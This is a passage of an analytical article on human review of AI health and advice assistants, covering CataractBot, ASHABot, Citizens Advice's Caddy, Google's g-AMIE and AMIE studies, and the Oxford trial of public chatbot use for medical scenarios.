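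Patients and their attendants, the relatives or friends who look after them, write to CataractBot on WhatsApp in English or one of four Indian languages. They can also speak or tap a suggested question. *Learnings from a Large-Scale Deployment* (Sachdeva, Ramjee and colleagues, 2024) reports that one attendant asked, "Can I stitch on sewing machine after the operation?"

GPT-4 first classifies the message as medical, logistical or small talk. A question about sewing is medical, so the patient's surgeon checks the answer. Questions about appointments or insurance go to a patient coordinator, who schedules operations.

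The system then finds the three closest passages in a knowledge base that hospital staff compiled from care guidelines, consent forms and common questions. GPT-4 may answer only from those passages. If they don't contain the answer, it replies that it doesn't know. The reply arrives in about nine seconds, with a question mark beside it to show that nobody has checked it.

The surgeon receives the question, the reply, the documents the reply was based on and basic facts about the patient, with the prompt "Is the answer accurate and complete?" If the surgeon taps "Yes", the question mark becomes a green tick and the user gets a notification. "No" produces a red cross and a message asking the user to wait for a correction. A third button passes the question to a coordinator. If the surgeon hasn't responded after three hours, the question also goes to a second doctor, and after six hours both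 doctors get a reminder.

To correct an answer, the surgeon types a note in any form, and GPT-4 merges it with the original reply. For the sewing question, the surgeon wrote that it was better to wait a month. The user gets the merged answer with a green tick marking it as verified, although no doctor has read that version. Sachdeva and colleagues checked 60 merged answers and found that GPT-4 had included the correction properly in all of them, but with a sample of that size, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 5%.

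Every evening a senior cataract surgeon receives a spreadsheet of corrected answers. The surgeon decides which ones apply to patients in general, edits them if necessary, and approves them for the knowledge base. The system adds them overnight and tells GPT-4 to prioritize them. For the sewing question, the senior surgeon changed the month to "around 3 weeks", so the next person to ask would probably get a different answer from the first.

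### Twenty-four weeks of answers

During the 24-week deployment, 318 people sent 1,992 messages, of which 195 were small talk. Five doctors and two coordinators were responsible for checking the replies to the other 1,797. The split between medical and logistical questions in the table is calculated from percentages that Sachdeva and colleagues give.

| Outcome | Medical | Logistical | All |
|---|---|---|---|
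| Approved | 1,065 | 282 | 1,347 |
| Rejected and corrected | 187 | 114 | 301 |
| Rejected but never corrected | 8 | 10 | 18 |
| Never checked | 8 | 123 | 131 |
| Total | 1,268 | 529 | 1,797 |

Staff judged 65.60% of answers accurate and complete in the first four weeks and 84.62% in the last four. The share of "I don't know" replies fell by about eight percentage points, which explains only part of this 19-point rise. Most of the rest probably came from the corrections that staff had added to the knowledge base.

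However, the study had no comparison group, and the people who wrote the corrections also judged the later answers. In an earlier pilot with 49 patients and attendants, a doctor said that the answers had improved and added, "I am mostly just saying yes". The system may have improved, the doctor may have become less careful (the automation bias seen with drafted replies), or both. The researchers found only five invented answers in the logs. In one, CataractBot told a patient who had typed "Reports?" that the surgical team already had the test reports. The researchers did not ask other doctors to recheck the approved answers, so nobody knows how many of the 1,347 were wrong.

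Checking took little of the doctors' time. One of them estimated 15 to 20 seconds per answer, or about nine hours for all 1,797 answers. Staff usually sent a correction about a minute and a half after rejecting an answer, which adds roughly eight hours. Seven people shared those 17 hours over 24 weeks. A service that gets 100,000 questions a day would need more than 400 hours of checking daily, even at 15 seconds per answer.

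Yet users waited an average of 160 minutes for staff to check an answer, and nearly all of that time passed before anyone looked at the question. In the pilot, staff did most of their checking at lunch or after 4 pm, and one doctor kept mobile data switched off between breaks. Because of such delays, 52% of medical questions and 69% of logistical ones went to the second reviewer in the longer deployment. A newer model than GPT-4 would probably get more answers right, but it would not make staff available sooner.

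### Acting before the doctor replies

Of the 319 replies that staff rejected, 145 were "I don't know", which may frustrate patients but can hardly mislead them. The other 174 gave users something to act on, and made up about one in nine of all the replies that contained an answer.

Many of these answers were incomplete rather than false. About two-thirds of the corrections to medical answers added information, and about 8% fixed a factual error, often on a point on which doctors disagree. For example, CataractBot told one user that a patient could return to a normal diet after surgery, but the doctor advised against oily food because it can cause coughing, which strains the eyes. A patient who followed the first answer could have eaten oily food before the correction arrived.

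For a few questions, a delay of nearly three hours makes the check useless. An attendant in the pilot pointed out that the patient needed eye drops every two hours, so a later answer about the drops "defeated" the purpose. Another attendant was alarmed to read that a cough on the day of surgery was dangerous, and only later learned from the doctor's correction that it was fine.

Neither study measured how many people acted on an answer before a doctor had checked it. In interviews, users said they understood the icons, and one said that even his father did. People with non-urgent questions were content to wait, but those with urgent ones sometimes looked up the unverified answer on Google, which the hospital had hoped to avoid. Notifications also mattered, because it is easy to miss the icon changing from a question mark to a tick.

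Four participants said that they trusted unverified answers less after seeing a doctor correct one. This may be the right response, although Ramjee and colleagues present it as a drawback. Staff marked 29% of the pilot's answers as wrong or incomplete, so a user who ignored the question mark on unverified answers would have been too trusting. But the question mark is the same whether an answer was copied from the hospital's guidelines or extrapolated from a loosely related passage, and it doesn't show how long the check will take.

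For illnesses such as cancer, Ramjee and colleagues suggest sending only verified answers, and they call for a study comparing this with sending answers at once and verifying them afterwards. They chose cataract surgery for a first test partly because it is short and usually successful. A hospital could also mix the two approaches by sending answers about diet at once and holding answers about medicines until they are verified. It would then need enough staff to verify the answers about medicines before the patient's next dose.

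### Questions that nobody answered

Sachdeva and colleagues write that experts often overlooked patient-specific questions. This was mainly a problem with logistical questions, which coordinators handled. Coordinators left 133 of 529 logistical questions, or one in four, without a confirmation or correction, while doctors left 16 of 1,268 medical ones.

Most of the neglected logistical questions came the day before an operation, when families were waiting for the hospital to phone with a time. CataractBot had no access to the schedule, so it replied that it couldn't answer. Some people then asked again or tapped one suggested question after another. One attendant asked when to come to the hospital, then tapped suggested questions nine times, at one point asking for the inpatient department's phone number.

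Sachdeva and colleagues blame the coordinators' incentives. Correcting a general answer improves the knowledge base, so the same question should need less work next time, but nobody can reuse an answer that tells one family to come at 8 am. This is plausible, but the study doesn't separate it from the simpler explanation that two coordinators faced a rush of repeated questions. The researchers suggest connecting the assistant to the hospital's patient records, which would raise privacy concerns. The hospital could instead text each family its surgery time, which would remove many of the questions without giving a language model any records.

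Around 9% of corrections contained a clarifying question from staff, such as a request for the patient's identification number. But CataractBot couldn't hold a conversation over several turns, so when the user supplied the number, it replied "I don't know" again.

A reviewer can also lack information that the hospital already has. An attendant in the pilot asked whether it was safe to postpone an operation until February, and the doctor replied, "Please come and check." The attendant was annoyed, because the patient had already had a full examination and another visit would take two or three hours.

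### Corrections that disagree

Feeding corrections back into the knowledge base makes each one more useful, but it also spreads a reviewer's mistakes beyond the user who asked the question. During the pilot, the senior surgeon approved an answer in which the hospital's phone number had an extra digit. CataractBot gave the wrong number to three people before anyone fixed it.

Disagreement between doctors was harder to fix. CataractBot told a user that patients could wash their hair ten days after surgery, and a doctor approved the answer. Another doctor later changed it to two weeks, and the senior surgeon added that version to the knowledge base too. After that, the assistant sometimes answered "10 days", "2 weeks" or "10-14 days", and doctors kept correcting it to whichever they preferred. A groundedness check would have passed all three answers, because the knowledge base supported each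 one.

Part of the error rate reflects this disagreement between doctors, because an answer of ten days counted as accurate or inaccurate depending on which doctor checked it.

Sachdeva and colleagues propose a separate section of the knowledge base for each doctor, with standard answers in which surgeons fill in their own waiting times. Patients would then get the advice their own surgeon would give in person. That works if both waiting times are safe. If one isn't, the hospital should settle the question rather than store both answers. The senior surgeon who approved corrections worked from a spreadsheet of new answers. At the very least, whoever does this job should also have a clear view of the existing answers on the subject, as the researchers recommend.

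Editing an answer for general use can remove advice a patient needs. One doctor wrote that a patient could read during recovery if comfortable with their existing glasses, and could otherwise ask about temporary ones at the next visit. The senior surgeon shortened this to say that patients can resume reading, which doesn't help someone whose glasses don't work after the operation.

### Asking several nurses at once

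*ASHABot* (Ramjee, Meena and colleagues, 2024) adapted the same software for community health workers, known as ASHAs, in the Indian state of Rajasthan. ASHAs get three to four weeks of initial training and advise families on pregnancy, vaccination and contraception. Their supervisors, nurse-midwives with 18 months of training, are usually too busy to check every answer, so ASHABot contacts them only when its knowledge base has no answer.

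The system sends such a question to several nurse-midwives and waits for at least three relevant replies. It then merges the replies into one answer, using the most common view or a majority vote if they conflict. Doctors on the research team approve any additions to the knowledge base. Asking several people makes sense if no single reviewer is likely to know the answer, but it multiplies the work of reviewing.

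Over 107 days, 20 ASHAs sent 1,761 messages. ASHABot replied "I don't know" to 264 clinical questions and sent the 15 nurse-midwives 6,915 requests for help. They agreed to 1,491. Only 19 questions received enough replies for a merged answer, or about one for every 364 requests. Those answers took 59 hours on average, and by then the ASHAs had usually found the answer another way.

The nurse-midwives had several reasons for not replying. They received no pay or credit, and some thought the questions too basic. Others didn't want a record of what they didn't know. Many questions also lacked the facts needed to answer them. One nurse-midwife didn't answer a question about how long a pregnant woman could safely walk, because the answer depends on whether the pregnancy is high-risk and the system gave her no way to ask. Requiring three replies makes this worse, since another volunteer is needed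 whenever a careful person declines to answer.

Even if every request had succeeded, this kind of review would catch only the questions ASHABot couldn't answer. In a trial run before the deployment, field workers asked ASHABot 374 questions. It replied "I don't know" to 75. Of its other 299 answers, 17 were incomplete and nine were inaccurate. Under the rule used in the field, the 75 unanswered questions would have gone to nurse-midwives, but the 26 flawed answers would have gone straight to the ASHAs. Three of the inaccurate answers came from discrepancies in government-approved documents, which the team then corrected by hand.

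### Caddy holds the draft

At Citizens Advice, the questions come from advisers, often trainees, who are helping clients. According to Stanford Law School's *How AI is Augmenting Human-Led Legal Advice at Citizens Advice*, trainees used to message a supervisor about difficult cases, and clients had to wait because there were too few experienced supervisors. Now trainees ask Caddy, which searches GOV.UK and the charity's own guidance and drafts an answer with links.

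The supervisor must press thumbs up or thumbs down on the draft and can add comments. If the supervisor approves the draft, the adviser receives it and any comments. If not, the adviser sees only the comments, as the developers' guide *Introducing Caddy* explains. The adviser then rewords the answer to suit the client, who always speaks to a person.

Citizens Advice piloted Caddy at six local offices for four to six weeks. The government's Incubator for Artificial Intelligence developed the tool with the charity, and its project summary, *Caddy*, reports results from a randomised controlled trial. Supervisors approved 80% of drafts without revising them, and an approved answer came back in about four minutes. The results cover more than 1,000 calls, according to UKAuthority's *i.AI to extend use of Caddy customer service AI assistant*. Advisers who had Caddy were about twice as likely as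 those in a control group to say they felt confident in their advice, and one and a half times as likely to say they could resolve the client's problem.

The government says that Caddy halved response times. Stanford Law School says they fell from ten minutes to four, which is a drop of more than half. Newsio's *Phone waiting times for public services could be cut in half* (2025) reports a different measure, the average length of a phone call, which fell from eight minutes to four.

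The time saving is probably real, since a supervisor can read a draft faster than research and type an answer. The evidence on quality is weaker. The published summaries don't report how many advisers took part or whether anyone checked the advice clients finally received. Stanford Law School treats the 80% as the share of correct answers, but a supervisor can approve a wrong draft or revise a correct one. Advisers' confidence is useful only if the advice is right, and it may have come partly from knowing that a supervisor had approved every answer.

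Holding the draft has one clear advantage over CataractBot's approach: if a supervisor notices an error in one of the remaining 20% of drafts, neither the adviser nor the client reads it. The adviser has to wait four minutes for the check, compared with 160 minutes for a verdict in CataractBot. Supervisors at Citizens Advice can respond that fast because answering advisers' questions is part of their job, while the eye surgeons were in the operating theatre. If Caddy's supervisors took nearly three hours, clients would have to ring back, and the charity might well face the same choice as the hospital.

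### Fewer checks for low-risk questions

Caddy reduces the time a supervisor spends on each question, but a supervisor must still check every answer. Some advisers in the pilot asked to approve answers themselves in low-risk cases. By early 2025, the team was exploring this for experienced advisers. It also planned a bank of vetted answers that advisers could use without a supervisor's approval. The bank might one day support a chatbot for clients with basic questions.

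It is hard to tell which questions carry little risk. A small mistake in answering the Leeds carer's basic-sounding question about her pay rise could cost her the whole allowance, and a rule based on topic alone would miss that risk. It would be safer for supervisors to keep checking any answer that depends on a threshold, a deadline or a decision the client can't reverse. Vetted answers also go out of date, so every entry in the bank needs a review date and someone who will remove it when the rule changes.

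Responsibility is another obstacle. Stuart Pearson of Citizens Advice calls the supervisor a crucial safeguard in *Building Caddy*, a set of answers published by SCVO, Scotland's umbrella body for charities, although he expects some automation for consistently correct responses. He also says Caddy fits the accreditation that British organisations need for immigration advice, because the system gives no advice directly and a supervisor working under the accreditation validates each response. If advisers approved their own answers, the charity would need another way to meet that standard.

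Caddy has spread more slowly than its developers hoped. Citizens Advice planned a national rollout for 2025, but by September 2026 more than 40 of about 250 offices used it and over 70 were on a waiting list, according to the Incubator's page *Building better frontline services*. Advisers gave it a 90% approval rating, which is not comparable with the 80% of drafts that supervisors passed because it measures advisers' opinion of the tool. The page also describes human checks as happening "when needed". In earlier descriptions, a person checked every response, so some offices may already let certain answers through without a supervisor's check.

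### When the user is a trained adviser

Suppose the carer from Leeds phones Citizens Advice instead of typing her question into an assistant. The adviser asks which benefit she receives and what she will earn, then enters both into Caddy. Caddy drafts a reply saying that £207 is over the limit. The supervisor adds, "Ask if she pays into a pension." The adviser asks, the carer says she pays £8 a week, and the adviser tells her that she can accept the raise. Caddy's draft is no better than one a public chatbot might have produced, but two people had a chance to notice the missing fact, and the adviser could ask her for it.

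The supervisor's check depends on what the adviser passes on. The supervisor sees a summary of the client's situation, so if the adviser leaves out that the carer's hours vary from week to week, the supervisor may approve an answer that doesn't fit her. The adviser and supervisor also aren't fully independent checks, because a trainee who receives an approved answer has little reason to question it.

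A similar experiment at England's Department for Education found that an assistant's usefulness depended heavily on who was using it. *Experimenting with generative AI to support delivery officers at DfE* (2026), by dxw, the digital agency that worked on the project, describes a central team of specialists who answer regional officers' policy questions. The project tested two assistants over three months, first on old questions and then on new ones during a two-week diary study. The assistants couldn't handle questions that depended on local circumstances, but they helped specialists who already knew those circumstances find the relevant parts of the national guidance.

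dxw concludes that users need enough knowledge to recognise an inaccurate answer and may have to reword a question before the assistant can deal with it. The form of the answer mattered as well. Specialists could use authoritative text with links to exact sections, but generalists needed something they could understand quickly, so a later version used different voices for different parts of an answer. The account gives no error rates, and dxw helped to build the assistants, so it is better evidence about how people used them than about how well they worked.

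The ASHAs show that some training is not enough. They too pass answers on to other people, and several stopped double-checking ASHABot after its answers matched what they already knew. One ASHA reassured two women that a contraceptive injection would not make them infertile by showing them ASHABot's answer, and both came for the injection the next morning. The answer was correct, but no nurse-midwife had seen it, and the women were no better able to judge it than she was.

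A human check can also make things worse. ASHABot told the most active ASHA that people should take iron tablets in the morning on an empty stomach, which was correct according to Ramjee and colleagues. She had learned to recommend them at night after food, so she asked her nurse-midwife, who agreed with her.

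## Guardrails that reserve advice for a doctor: Google's g-AMIE

CataractBot and Caddy both draft an answer, which a person then checks. Google's research system g-AMIE divides the work between AI and doctor at an earlier stage. It interviews a patient by text chat but is not allowed to tell the patient what is wrong or what to do. A doctor later reads and edits its notes and a draft message, then decides whether to send the message to the patient. GOV.UK Chat also refuses some requests for advice, but it has no human adviser to handle them.

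Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues introduced g-AMIE in July 2025 in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*. AMIE is Google's name for its experimental systems for medical conversations, and the "g" stands for "guardrailed". The guardrails reserve advice for a doctor partly because diagnosing and treating individual patients is a legally regulated activity for which a licensed professional must answer. Many American nurse practitioners and physician assistants already see patients under varying degrees of supervision by doctors.

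### From the interview to a draft message

The interview has three phases. In the first, a dialogue agent (a language model with its own instructions) asks about the patient's symptoms, medical history and circumstances. Before each reply, it updates a summary of what the patient has said and uses it to choose the next question. Once it has enough information to list possible diagnoses, or reaches a limit on the number of turns, it moves to the second phase and asks questions that help tell those diagnoses apart. In the third phase, it gives the patient a summary to correct or add to, invites final questions, and explains that a doctor will review the conversation.

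The dialogue agent's instructions forbid individual advice, but Vedadi and colleagues didn't think this was enough. Worried patients press for a diagnosis, and a model trained to be helpful may give one. A separate guardrail agent therefore checks every reply before the patient sees it. If it finds advice, it rewrites the reply, making at most three attempts so that the patient doesn't wait too long.

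The guardrail agent works from a written definition of advice and 11 labelled examples. To test it, three medical students labelled 1,309 turns from 100 conversations between actors and an earlier version of AMIE. The underlying model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, agreed with the final labels about 96% of the time. This figure may be optimistic, because the researchers also used these conversations to refine the agent's instructions. Even at 96%, the agent would misjudge about one turn in every two 13-turn conversations, sometimes by flagging a harmless reply.

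After the chat, another agent writes what doctors call a SOAP note, which has four parts: subjective (what the patient reported), objective (measurements such as temperature), assessment (possible diagnoses, with reasons) and plan (tests, treatments and referrals). The agent writes the subjective and objective parts first and bases the other two on them. It then drafts a message to the patient in plain language.

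Ten outpatient doctors helped design the review screen, each sketching what they would want to see before approving a diagnosis. All ten preferred the SOAP format, which they knew from their training, and wanted access to the full conversation. The final screen has the conversation on the left, the note in the middle and the message on the right. The reviewing doctor can edit the note and the message, then either send the message or ask the patient for a further consultation.

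### Checking symptoms and checking medicine

g-AMIE does not search a curated library. It writes the note from the conversation, using whatever medical knowledge the model acquired in training. The reviewing doctor can therefore check easily whether the patient really said that the pain starts after meals. But if the draft recommends an acid-lowering medicine twice a day, nothing in the conversation shows whether that is the right dose. The doctor has to know or look it up.

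In the g-AMIE study, evaluators scored a note's accuracy by checking whether the conversation supported each statement, which is a test of groundedness. The researchers assessed medical correctness separately by comparing diagnoses and plans with an answer key for each case. By an automatic count, g-AMIE's plans included only 38.5% of the steps in the key, although the clinicians' plans included slightly fewer.

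Doctors can find some mistakes by checking the note against the conversation. In one case, g-AMIE's note missed the patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and so treated an inflamed gallbladder as less likely. Vedadi and colleagues put g-AMIE's rate of invented details at 12.5%, similar to the rates at which the clinicians misremembered things, and report that reviewing doctors consistently corrected such details. That is a much better result than in the simulation with planted errors in drafted replies, but the evidence is weaker because it comes from a qualitative reading of the edits rather than a count of planted errors.

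A version of AMIE for managing illness over time does consult a library, which Google describes as hundreds of pages of authoritative clinical text. In a study with patient actors, its plans were more precise and closer to guidelines than those of 21 primary care doctors. If the two designs were combined, the review screen could show the relevant guideline beside each recommendation, much as Caddy gives supervisors links, but someone would have to keep the guidelines current.

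### Sixty scenarios and three kinds of interviewer

In the main study, actors played patients in 60 written scenarios. For each scenario, the same actor chatted by text separately with g-AMIE, an early-career doctor, and a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. The two comparison groups each had 20 clinicians, who worked under the same ban on individual advice and wrote their own notes and messages. A separate group of 20 experienced doctors reviewed the results without knowing who had conducted the interview, and another 19 doctors rated the outcome.

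| Share of the 60 scenarios, unless stated | g-AMIE | Doctors | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat definitely contained individual advice | 0% | 15% | 5% |
| Average share of listed warning signs covered | 64% | 40% | 52% |
| Most likely diagnosis was correct | 82% | 53% | 63% |
| Reviewer accepted the message, with or without edits | 93% | 80% | 93% |
| Final result rated favourably | 68% | 35% | 43% |
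| Final result rated poor or very poor | 20% | 35% | 25% |

For the last row, evaluators were to rate a result as poor if the reviewing doctor left a clinically significant error uncorrected or made the wrong decision about the message. They gave this rating in about 12 of g-AMIE's 60 cases, fewer than in either comparison group but still one in five.

Review did not reliably improve the diagnoses. The reviewing doctors' edits improved g-AMIE's list of possible diagnoses in about four cases and made it worse in 13. The edits improved the comparison doctors' lists in 12 cases. Part of this difference may be statistical, since a good list has more room to get worse than a bad one. The evaluators agreed with the reviewer's decision in only half of g-AMIE's cases, and in 43% they thought the reviewer had not edited the message appropriately.

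Reviewers often added missing tests or a warning about when to seek urgent care, and their edits improved g-AMIE's recommendations for follow-up. The reviewers had no training in the task, and some wrote for billing or for other clinicians, which the evaluators may not have valued. Still, the study gives better evidence that a doctor can take responsibility for g-AMIE's messages than that the doctor's edits make them more accurate.

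Doctors spent about 40% less time reviewing a case than conducting a full consultation by text. The time for full consultations comes from an earlier study, so the comparison is rough. The saving could be smaller against a spoken consultation, because typing is slow. Doctors took slightly longer to review g-AMIE's notes than the clinicians' notes, probably because g-AMIE wrote more. In interviews, seven of the reviewers said editing was mentally demanding. They often cut g-AMIE's explanations of why it had suggested each diagnosis.

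### Where information becomes advice

Vedadi and colleagues define individual medical advice as either a diagnosis based on the patient's own symptoms, history or test results, or a recommendation tailored to the patient, including medicines, tests, referrals and lifestyle changes. Under this definition, g-AMIE could say that ulcers often cause burning pain, but not that this patient's pain sounds like an ulcer.

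Actual sentences from the chats are harder to classify. g-AMIE told one patient that a more detailed log of blood pressure readings would be helpful. A nurse practitioner explained what a molar pregnancy is to a patient whose pathology report had already named it, and added that her hormone level should be monitored. The evaluators did not class either chat as definitely containing advice. A doctor clearly broke the rule by telling a pregnant patient with epilepsy that her dose needed adjusting and promising to order blood tests for that reason.

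The three medical students agreed on only 80% of turns when they labelled the earlier conversations. The researchers based the final labels on the two students who agreed most often, so the guardrail agent learned one fairly consistent reading of the rule. In the main study, a single evaluator judged whether each chat contained advice, and another evaluator might have judged some chats differently.

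The comparison also depends on how strict the count is. Definite advice appeared in none of g-AMIE's chats, nine of the doctors' and three of those by nurse practitioners and physician assistants. If unclear and probable cases are included, the totals rise to six, 17 and five. On this broader count, g-AMIE did no better than the nurse practitioners and physician assistants, and the difference between them on the strict count could easily be due to chance. The doctors' higher rate is harder to attribute to chance.

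Vedadi and colleagues, whose work Google's parent company funded, say the study probably underestimates clinicians. The clinicians received no training in withholding advice or in text consultations, whereas the researchers had built and tuned g-AMIE for this task. The doctors in the comparison group had a median of 4.5 years' experience. Medical schools often teach students to connect each question to a possible diagnosis, and doctors in independent practice normally tell patients what they think, so it would be unfair to conclude that doctors are bad at following rules. The low coverage scores don't necessarily show poor interviews either, because a good clinician wouldn't ask about every warning sign on a checklist.

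### The patient who asks about cancer

One scenario shows how the restriction could affect a patient. Amy Zhang, a fictional 47-year-old, has burning stomach pain and has lost weight. When g-AMIE summarises the chat and asks what it has missed, she mentions that her vomit looked like coffee grounds, a possible sign of internal bleeding. g-AMIE replies that this "can be a sign of something significant" and asks whether she has other questions. It will not recommend tests. When she asks whether this could be something serious like cancer, it says that it can't discuss specific possibilities and that a doctor's instructions will follow by email.

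The guardrail worked as intended, and the summary highlighted a vital fact. However, Amy leaves the chat knowing that something may be seriously wrong but not what to do about it. The message she later receives lists stomach cancer as a less likely possibility and recommends an urgent examination with a camera. It answers her question, but no one is there to explain it when she reads it.

Actors rated g-AMIE higher than both groups of clinicians for empathy and for addressing concerns. These ratings are little evidence of how patients would feel about having advice deferred to a doctor, because the researchers had told the actors not to expect a diagnosis, and the actors filled in their questionnaires after the chat, before any wait for an email. A frightened patient might judge the same conversation differently. g-AMIE could at least tell patients when the doctor will reply and give them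 a number to ring in the meantime.

The delay is more serious in an emergency. The reviewing doctor added a paragraph telling Amy to go to hospital if the vomiting returned or if she noticed blood, severe pain or other warning signs. In a clinic, she would see that warning only after a doctor had opened her case. At the eye hospital in Bangalore, users waited an average of 160 minutes for staff to check an answer. Read literally, the definition of individual advice forbids g-AMIE from telling a particular patient to go to hospital. The clinician from the second comparison group who interviewed Amy also ended the chat without telling her to seek urgent care, so the rule is at least part of the problem.

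The review screen also made urgent action difficult. Reviewers could choose only the message or another consultation, but they wanted to be able to phone a patient, order tests or call an ambulance. In several scenarios, the plan failed to move the patient to a video or in-person appointment when the answer key required it, regardless of who had conducted the interview.

A safer design would let the system give advice in an emergency. It could send a fixed message that doctors had approved in advance, like the one in the South Carolina assistant for mothers, and alert a doctor on duty at the same time. The system would still have to recognise the emergency, which automatic filters did poorly with real patients' text messages. A later Google system, the "AI co-clinician", has a module called the Planner that monitors whether another module, the Talker, stays within safe limits during the conversation.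 In simulated video visits, experienced doctors were still better than this system at spotting critical warning signs, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's "AI co-clinician" beats GPT-5.4 in blind doctor tests*.

### Real patients in Boston

Google and a Boston hospital have since tested AMIE on real patients, but without g-AMIE's restriction. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) reports on 100 adults who chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent appointment at a primary care clinic. AMIE told them about possible diagnoses and presented these as matters to discuss with their doctor.

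The safeguard was a doctor who watched each chat live on a shared screen. The doctor could stop the chat if the patient was in danger or distress, if the conversation could cause clinical harm, or if the patient asked. Immediately afterwards, the doctor spoke to the patient and corrected any errors. The patient's appointment was with a different clinician, who was meant to receive the transcript and a summary beforehand.

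No supervisor stopped any of the 100 chats, which is compatible with a true stoppage rate of up to about 3%. In the version of the study released in March 2026, though, supervisors spoke up in three cases: to rule out an emergency, to explain when to seek emergency care, and to correct AMIE's claim that a past operation had not yet happened. The version published in *The Lancet* in October includes one hallucination and clinical clarifications in five cases, according to TechTarget's *Google AI chatbot performs well in primary care settings*.

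The study doesn't answer the question about Amy. Clinic staff had already screened out people who needed emergency care, and no participant turned out to need it. The researchers also excluded pregnant patients and people seeking help with their mental health.

Eight weeks after the appointments, the researchers checked the medical records of the 98 patients who had attended. The final diagnosis was among AMIE's first seven suggestions in 90% of cases and was its first suggestion in 56%. In 52 cases no test had confirmed the final diagnosis, and the clinician who made it may have read AMIE's suggestions first, which could have raised the agreement. Evaluators who didn't know the source found AMIE's treatment plans about as safe and appropriate as the clinicians', but less practical and less cost-effective. AMIE could not examine patients or see their records.

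Patients' attitudes to AI became more favourable after the chat, but fewer than half thought that AMIE seemed honest and trustworthy, or that it would keep their information confidential. They also rated its empathy and its handling of their concerns lower than doctors did, and lower than actors had in earlier AMIE studies. This is another reason to be cautious about the actors' enthusiasm for g-AMIE.

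Clinicians returned 60 questionnaires about the appointments. In 16, they said they had not had a chance to read AMIE's material, and in 33 of the other 44, they found it helpful. According to Libnanews' *AMIE*, one clinician rated it somewhat harmful, fearing that the mention of lymphoma, a cancer of the immune system, had made the patient anxious. Telling patients about possible diagnoses therefore has a drawback too. In the study, a supervising doctor was immediately available to discuss such a suggestion. Without one, a patient could spend up to five days worrying about lymphoma before the appointment.

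Live supervision also takes a lot of clinicians' time, since one doctor watches the whole interview and another clinician then sees the patient. g-AMIE avoids this by delaying the review, but the Boston study did not test delayed review. Because every participant used AMIE, the study also can't show whether patients fared better than they would have with an ordinary appointment. A randomised trial could show this, and Google Research's *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations* describes an ongoing one that Google is running across the United States with the healthcare provider Included Health.

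## Presentation, uncertainty and the user: the Oxford trial and related experiments

Most people who ask a chatbot about their health have no system like g-AMIE to interview them and no doctor to edit the reply. They decide for themselves what to mention and what to do afterwards. In a randomised trial led by the University of Oxford, people who used chatbots this way did no better than people who used their usual methods, although the same chatbots did well when researchers gave them all the facts. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, traced where the information was lost.

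### The Oxford trial

Between August and October 2024, 1,298 adults in the UK each worked through up to two of ten medical scenarios, imagining that the symptoms were their own. For each one, they chose one of five levels of care, from self-care to an ambulance, and named the conditions behind their choice. Three doctors wrote the scenarios and agreed on the right level of care for each. Four other doctors listed the conditions that counted as relevant.

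Bean and colleagues randomly assigned participants to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. Each group produced 600 responses. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
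|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model named one while chatting with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Model alone chose the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

Participants with a chatbot named a relevant condition in at most 34.5% of cases. The control group did so in 47%, according to The Decoder's *AI's medical skills are stuck behind a human bottleneck*. Participants with a chatbot chose the right level of care in at most 44.2% of cases, which was not significantly different from the control group's rate. Guessing would have been right in 20% of cases. People in all four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

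Adam Mahdi, who ran the study, said in Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* that "AI has the medical knowledge, but people struggle to get useful advice from it". His explanation fits the results for naming conditions better than the results for choosing care. On their own, the models chose the right level of care only 56% of the time on average, so even perfect communication would have given many participants the wrong advice about where to seek care. Llama 3 alone did not do significantly better than the people who used it.

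The scoring may also have made the models look better than they were. An answer counted as correct if it included at least one relevant condition, no matter how many wrong ones it also included. Participants listed only 1.33 conditions on average, so a model that listed more had more chances to be right.

### What got lost in the conversation

The models named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases when they had the whole scenario, but in only about 69% of their chats with participants. The models evidently never received some of the necessary facts. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the chats, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out information the model needed. Seven of those 16 participants mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked, and the other nine did not.

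People often don't know what information a chatbot needs. *Metacognitive Demands and Strategies While Using Off-The-Shelf AI Conversational Agents* (2026) describes 15 people who used chatbots for health information. Six realised partway through that they had left something out, and seven were unsure of details such as when a symptom began or how often it occurred. One wanted the chatbot to list the information it had collected so far and what was still missing.

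A single missing fact can reverse a model's advice. Two people in the Oxford trial sent similar messages about a severe headache, in a scenario based on a subarachnoid haemorrhage (a bleed around the brain). One was correctly advised to seek emergency care, while the other was advised to lie down in a dark room. Bean and colleagues present this as an example of inconsistent models, but the statistics blog StatsChat (2026) points out that only the first person emphasised how suddenly the headache had started. Both explanations may be partly right. A doctor would have asked how the headache started before recommending a dark room.

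Participants also left at least half of the useful suggestions out of their final answers. A relevant condition came up in about 69% of chats but in no more than 34.5% of final answers. The useful suggestions were mixed with irrelevant ones, so participants did not simply ignore correct advice. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per chat, and only 34% of these were relevant. Of the conditions participants listed, 39% were relevant, which is only slightly better than picking at random from the chat.

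In two of the 30 chats, the model began with a correct answer and added wrong ones after the user supplied more details. In another, it recommended an incomplete American phone number and Australia's emergency line to someone in Britain. Several users also limited what the model could suggest by asking narrow questions such as "Could this be related to stress?" But some noticed mistakes and steered the conversation away from them.

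Retrieval did not prevent any of this. Command R+, which searches the internet before it answers, mentioned relevant conditions in the chats more often than the other two models, but its users named the fewest relevant conditions on average.

Bean and colleagues then replaced the participants with a language model that played the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time, far more often than the real participants, and their scores for each scenario were unrelated to the participants' scores. A developer who tested only with simulated patients would have missed most of the problem.

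### Are newer models easier to use?

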